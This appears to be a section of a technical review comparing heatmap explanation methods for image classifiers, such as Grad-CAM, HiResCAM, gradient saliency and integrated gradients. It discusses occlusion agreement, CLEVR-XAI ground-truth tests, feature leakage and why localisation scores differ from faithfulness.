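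Draelos and Carin compared Grad-CAM and HiResCAM on PASCAL VOC 2012, using versions of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 that end in one linear layer without pooling. They chose the best threshold for each method, class and network. Grad-CAM localised objects slightly better, although it misrepresents the network's calculation. Its mean IoU with the outlined objects was 31.8% on ResNet-34 and 29.4% on DenseNet-121, compared with 29.1% and 28.9% for HiResCAM.

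Draelos and Carin suggest that averaging makes Grad-CAM highlight positions the network did not use, and online workers' judgements of 250 pairs of maps fit this. For dogs, workers found Grad-CAM's highlighted area larger in 71% of comparisons and HiResCAM's larger in 14%. With exceptions such as potted plants, they also judged Grad-CAM more focused on the named object for most classes.

A larger highlighted area can mislead someone who uses the map to check a network's reasoning. Draelos and Carin show two lung abnormalities for which Grad-CAM made it seem that the network had relied on the body wall and the heart, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs. *Explainable multiple abnormality classification of chest CT volumes* (2021) compares the two methods on chest scans because of this risk.

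### Agreement with occlusion

Occlusion tests more directly which parts of a photograph contribute to the class score. An experimenter covers one patch at a time and records how much the score changes. Selvaraju and colleagues compared the resulting ranking of patches with the rankings from several heatmaps, averaging over 2,510 images from PASCAL VOC 2007. The table gives the rank correlations. The last column, calculated for this report, gives the corresponding chance that the heatmap and occlusion agree on which of two random patches matters more. These percentages are rough because the calculation assumes that the two sets of values have a bell-shaped joint distribution.

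| Heatmap | Rank correlation with occlusion | Agreement on two random patches |
|---|---|---|
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.261 | 59% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.254 | 59% |
| Contrastive excitation backpropagation | 0.220 | 57% |
| CAM | 0.208 | 57% |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.168 | 56% |
| No relation | 0 | 50% |

Selvaraju and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM is more faithful than the earlier methods. The correlations support only the weaker claim that all the maps contain some information about which patches matter, and that Grad-CAM's maps agree with occlusion slightly more often. The correlations don't justify treating a single Grad-CAM map as a reliable ranking of what the network used. CAM also needs a modified network, which may explain part of the gap between CAM and Grad-CAM.

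Faults in occlusion could also keep the correlations low. Many patches hardly affect the score, so their order is close to random. A grey square makes the image unlike those the network was trained on, and the square's edges may activate features in the network. Covering whole patches also produces a smooth map, which favours Grad-CAM over guided backpropagation, whose maps are speckled. The comparison did not include gradient saliency.

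### Questions about a single object

An object's outline is a better guide to what the network used if the experimenter controls where the evidence is. For *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, Arras, Osman and Samek generated 10,000 scenes with three to ten simple objects on a plain grey surface. They computed heatmaps for a network that answers questions such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" The answer depends on one object, and the background contains no information about the answer.

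The network answered 98.2% of these simple questions correctly. For the correct answers, the table gives the percentage of the heat that fell on the object the question asked about and the percentage that fell on any object. The rank score is the percentage of the N brightest pixels that lie on the object, where N is the number of pixels in the object. The last column gives the rank score for only the objects with more than 1,000 pixels.

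| Heatmap | Heat on the right object | Heat on any object | Rank score | Rank score, large objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 85 | 96 | 72 | 73 |
| Excitation backpropagation | 80 | 90 | 69 | 73 |
| Integrated gradients | 71 | 97 | 53 | 65 |
| Guided backpropagation | 58 | 72 | 53 | 63 |
| Gradient saliency | 49 | 66 | 34 | 55 |
| Input-times-gradient | 43 | 56 | 31 | 52 |
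| Grad-CAM | 9 | 32 | 17 | 55 |

Grad-CAM is last on the first three measures and well behind gradient saliency on the share of heat. Most results on natural photographs with VGG16 and ResNet50 show the opposite. Part of the gap comes from how Arras and colleagues turned each map into one number per pixel. They chose the best of ten rules for every method except Grad-CAM, whose map needs no such step. For the share of heat, the best rules squared the values. If one object pixel has a value of 3 and three background pixels each have a value of 1, squaring raises the object's share of the heat from half to three quarters. Squaring cannot change the order of positive values, so the rank scores are a fairer comparison. On large objects, Grad-CAM and gradient saliency have the same rank score, which suggests that the coarse grid explains much of Grad-CAM's poor result.

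The network's design probably explains much of the rest. The network combines the image with the question only after its four convolutional layers, so the last feature maps are the same for every question about a scene. Only the gradient can show which object the question concerns, and Grad-CAM reduces that gradient to one average per feature map. This agrees with the table, where less than a third of the heat that Grad-CAM places on objects falls on the right one (9 of 32 points), compared with about three quarters for gradient saliency.

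Guided backpropagation does well here, although it did badly in the randomisation tests and barely responds to the chosen class in image classifiers. Arras and colleagues suspect that the randomisation tests are too far removed from the original prediction. Another possible explanation is that guided backpropagation depends on which ReLUs are active, and the question changes this. By contrast, choosing another class in an image classifier changes only where the backward pass starts.

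The high share for integrated gradients depends on the baseline. With the average colour of the images as the baseline, 71% of the heat fell on the right object, but with a black baseline only 27% did. The average colour is grey, like the background, so the map stays dark there whatever the gradient is. Some of the map's accuracy therefore comes from the colours of the scene.

Even these outlines do not exactly match what the network used. A network might infer an object's shape from its shadow, which lies outside the outline, or compare several objects to find the right one. Arras and colleagues repeated the test with questions about colour, which can be answered only from the object itself. The results changed little, so shadows are unlikely to explain Grad-CAM's low scores.

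### Objects that are irrelevant to one of two networks

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, obtained nearly the opposite ranking. They pasted objects such as dogs and backpacks into photographs of scenes such as bedrooms and bamboo forests, so that every kind of object appeared in every kind of scene. They trained one ResNet50 to classify the objects and another to classify the scenes, both on the same 100,000 images.

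Removing the objects reduced the object classifier's accuracy from 91.1% to 9.7%, about the level of guessing, while the scene classifier's accuracy rose slightly, from 94.0% to 95.5%. A good heatmap should therefore be much hotter on the dog for the object classifier than for the scene classifier, and Grad-CAM showed the largest difference. This measure favours smooth maps. Yang and Kim rescale each map to run from 0 to 1 and average it over the object, and a speckled map has a low average almost everywhere, so its averages for the two classifiers can't differ much. But Grad-CAM also tracked the dog's importance best when they varied how many scene classes contained dogs, and that correlation doesn't depend on the map's scale.

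Yang and Kim also checked whether the scene classifier's map gives a pasted object less heat than the part of the scene it covers. In a second test, they optimised a dog-like patch until adding it hardly changed the network's outputs, then checked whether the heat in that region changed by less than 10%. Grad-CAM and gradient saliency did best on both tests. Most of the other methods gave the dog-like patch much more heat in over 80% of the images. Input-times-gradient and integrated gradients are vulnerable to this because the picture of the dog can show through in their maps. A map that never changed would pass the second test perfectly, so gradient saliency's result is more convincing when combined with its good score on the pasted objects.

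The contrast with CLEVR-XAI fits how Grad-CAM works. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over positions, which loses nothing at the last layer of a standard ResNet50. Yang and Kim's objects were also a third to a half the size of the scene, so they covered several cells of the grid. In CLEVR-XAI, the objects were often small, and the layers above the feature maps treated positions differently. So a ranking of heatmaps from one network is a poor guide to the ranking from the other.

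### Places where the evidence could have been

Trained networks show a close counterpart to the bare riverbank, which had high sensitivity but zero contribution. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) used images made of two blocks, one above the other. One block contained a handwritten 0 or 1, which determined the class, and the other contained the same uninformative pattern in every image. The digit was at the top or the bottom at random.

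The networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and blacking out the uninformative block left almost every prediction unchanged. Yet gradient saliency marked that block as well as the digit. When Shah and colleagues always put the digit at the top, the gradient marked only the digit. They call the marking of the uninformative block "feature leakage", because the map for one image also shows where the evidence lies in other images.

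They proved a version of this result for a very wide network with one hidden layer. Each image consists of blocks. One block in the first half contains the evidence for the class, and the others contain only weak noise. For a classifier with the widest possible margin between classes, the gradient can have the same size in every block of the first half and be zero in the second half. With ten blocks, the gradient can therefore mark five blocks equally, although only one contains the evidence.

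A digit in the other block would affect the score, so the gradient is wrong here only as a map of contributions. Multiplying the gradient by the input removes the leak if the empty blocks are exactly zero. This may not work for the images of digits, because their uninformative block contains a visible pattern.

Shah and colleagues also tested natural images. They kept either the $k$% of pixels with the largest gradients or the $k$% with the smallest, blacked out the rest, and trained new networks on each version. The difference in accuracy is

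$$\mathrm{DiffROAR}(k) = \mathrm{Acc}(\text{largest } k\%) - \mathrm{Acc}(\text{smallest } k\%).$$

The difference was negative for ordinary ResNets on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet whenever less than 40% of the pixels were kept, so the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful for classification than those with the largest. Networks trained to resist small, deliberate changes to their inputs gave positive differences, and on the two-block images their gradients marked only the digit.

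This is strong evidence against reading a large gradient as a sign of a useful pixel, but weaker evidence about what the original network used. The accuracy comes from new networks, which may use different features. They might also learn from the pattern of blacked-out pixels, which can reveal an object's outline. The two-block experiment avoids this problem because it leaves the network and the images intact.

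### Localisation as a stand-in for faithfulness

If a network recognises ducks partly by water, a faithful map highlights the water too, which lowers its localisation score however many photographs the test contains. Arras and colleagues cite two other examples of classifiers relying on context. Some fail to recognise a cow on a beach, and others detect a herd of sheep in an empty green landscape.

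A map can also score well on localisation when the network relies on the wrong features. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to distinguish doctors from nurses using images from a search engine, and Grad-CAM showed that it relied on faces and hairstyles. In the training images, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers added male nurses and female doctors, accuracy on a more balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%. A map that peaks on a doctor's face scores a hit in the pointing game if the annotation covers the whole person, so the map revealed the problem only because someone looked at which part of the person it marked.

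Draelos and Carin conclude that IoU should never be used to test whether an explanation is correct. They would use it only to study the network, with a map whose accuracy they can prove, such as CAM or HiResCAM on a suitable architecture. They take HiResCAM's low IoUs on PASCAL VOC as a sign that their networks relied partly on the background. Low IoU alone doesn't establish this, because a coarse grid would also lower it, as would a network that uses only part of the object, such as a dog's face. Measuring how much of the positive heat lies outside the object would help distinguish use of the background from use of only part of the object, though heat from a coarse cell can still spill over the outline.

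Researchers keep using localisation scores partly because the alternatives also have serious problems. An annotator's outline doesn't depend on any heatmap method, and scoring a map against it changes neither the photograph nor the network. Deletion tests, which remove the most highly ranked pixels first and track the network's confidence, leave the network unchanged but alter the photograph. According to *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, their results depend on how many pixels are removed at a time, what replaces them, and whether the test tracks the predicted class or the true one. The grey square over the duck's head shows how much the replacement can matter.

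In *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025), localisation was a reasonable stand-in for the deletion test at the input pixels, but not at the last layer, where people normally use CAM. The paper compares the two on a ResNet-18, using maps that keep only pixels whose importance is guaranteed to withstand small changes to the image. At the input pixels, relevance propagation and RISE localised best, and deleting their top pixels reduced confidence the most. Grad-CAM was near chance at localisation, and deleting its top pixels reduced confidence the least. At the last layer, the first deletion changed the prediction for most methods, including some that localised poorly. One possible reason is that deleting the top pixels of a coarse map removes large connected blocks, which can disrupt a prediction even if the map is only partly right.

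Work from 2026 mostly treats covering the object and showing what the network used as separate properties. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) distinguishes plausibility (agreement with human annotations) from faithfulness, and notes that a map can have a perfect IoU without being faithful. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) makes a similar distinction for training methods that act on a network's explanations. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* adds that a faithful map may reveal a shortcut that people don't want the network to use.

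Some benchmarks now report both faithfulness and localisation scores. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) applies 13 heatmap methods to eight convolutional networks and transformers, using the same 1,000 ImageNet images, and scores the two separately. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) reports IoU and two versions of the pointing game alongside deletion and its reverse, insertion, which restores pixels in order of importance. It treats the two groups of scores as complementary, because annotations need not match the evidence a network uses and altered images differ from the network's training images. A new heatmap method that improves only IoU may therefore be better for drawing boxes but no better at explaining what the network used.
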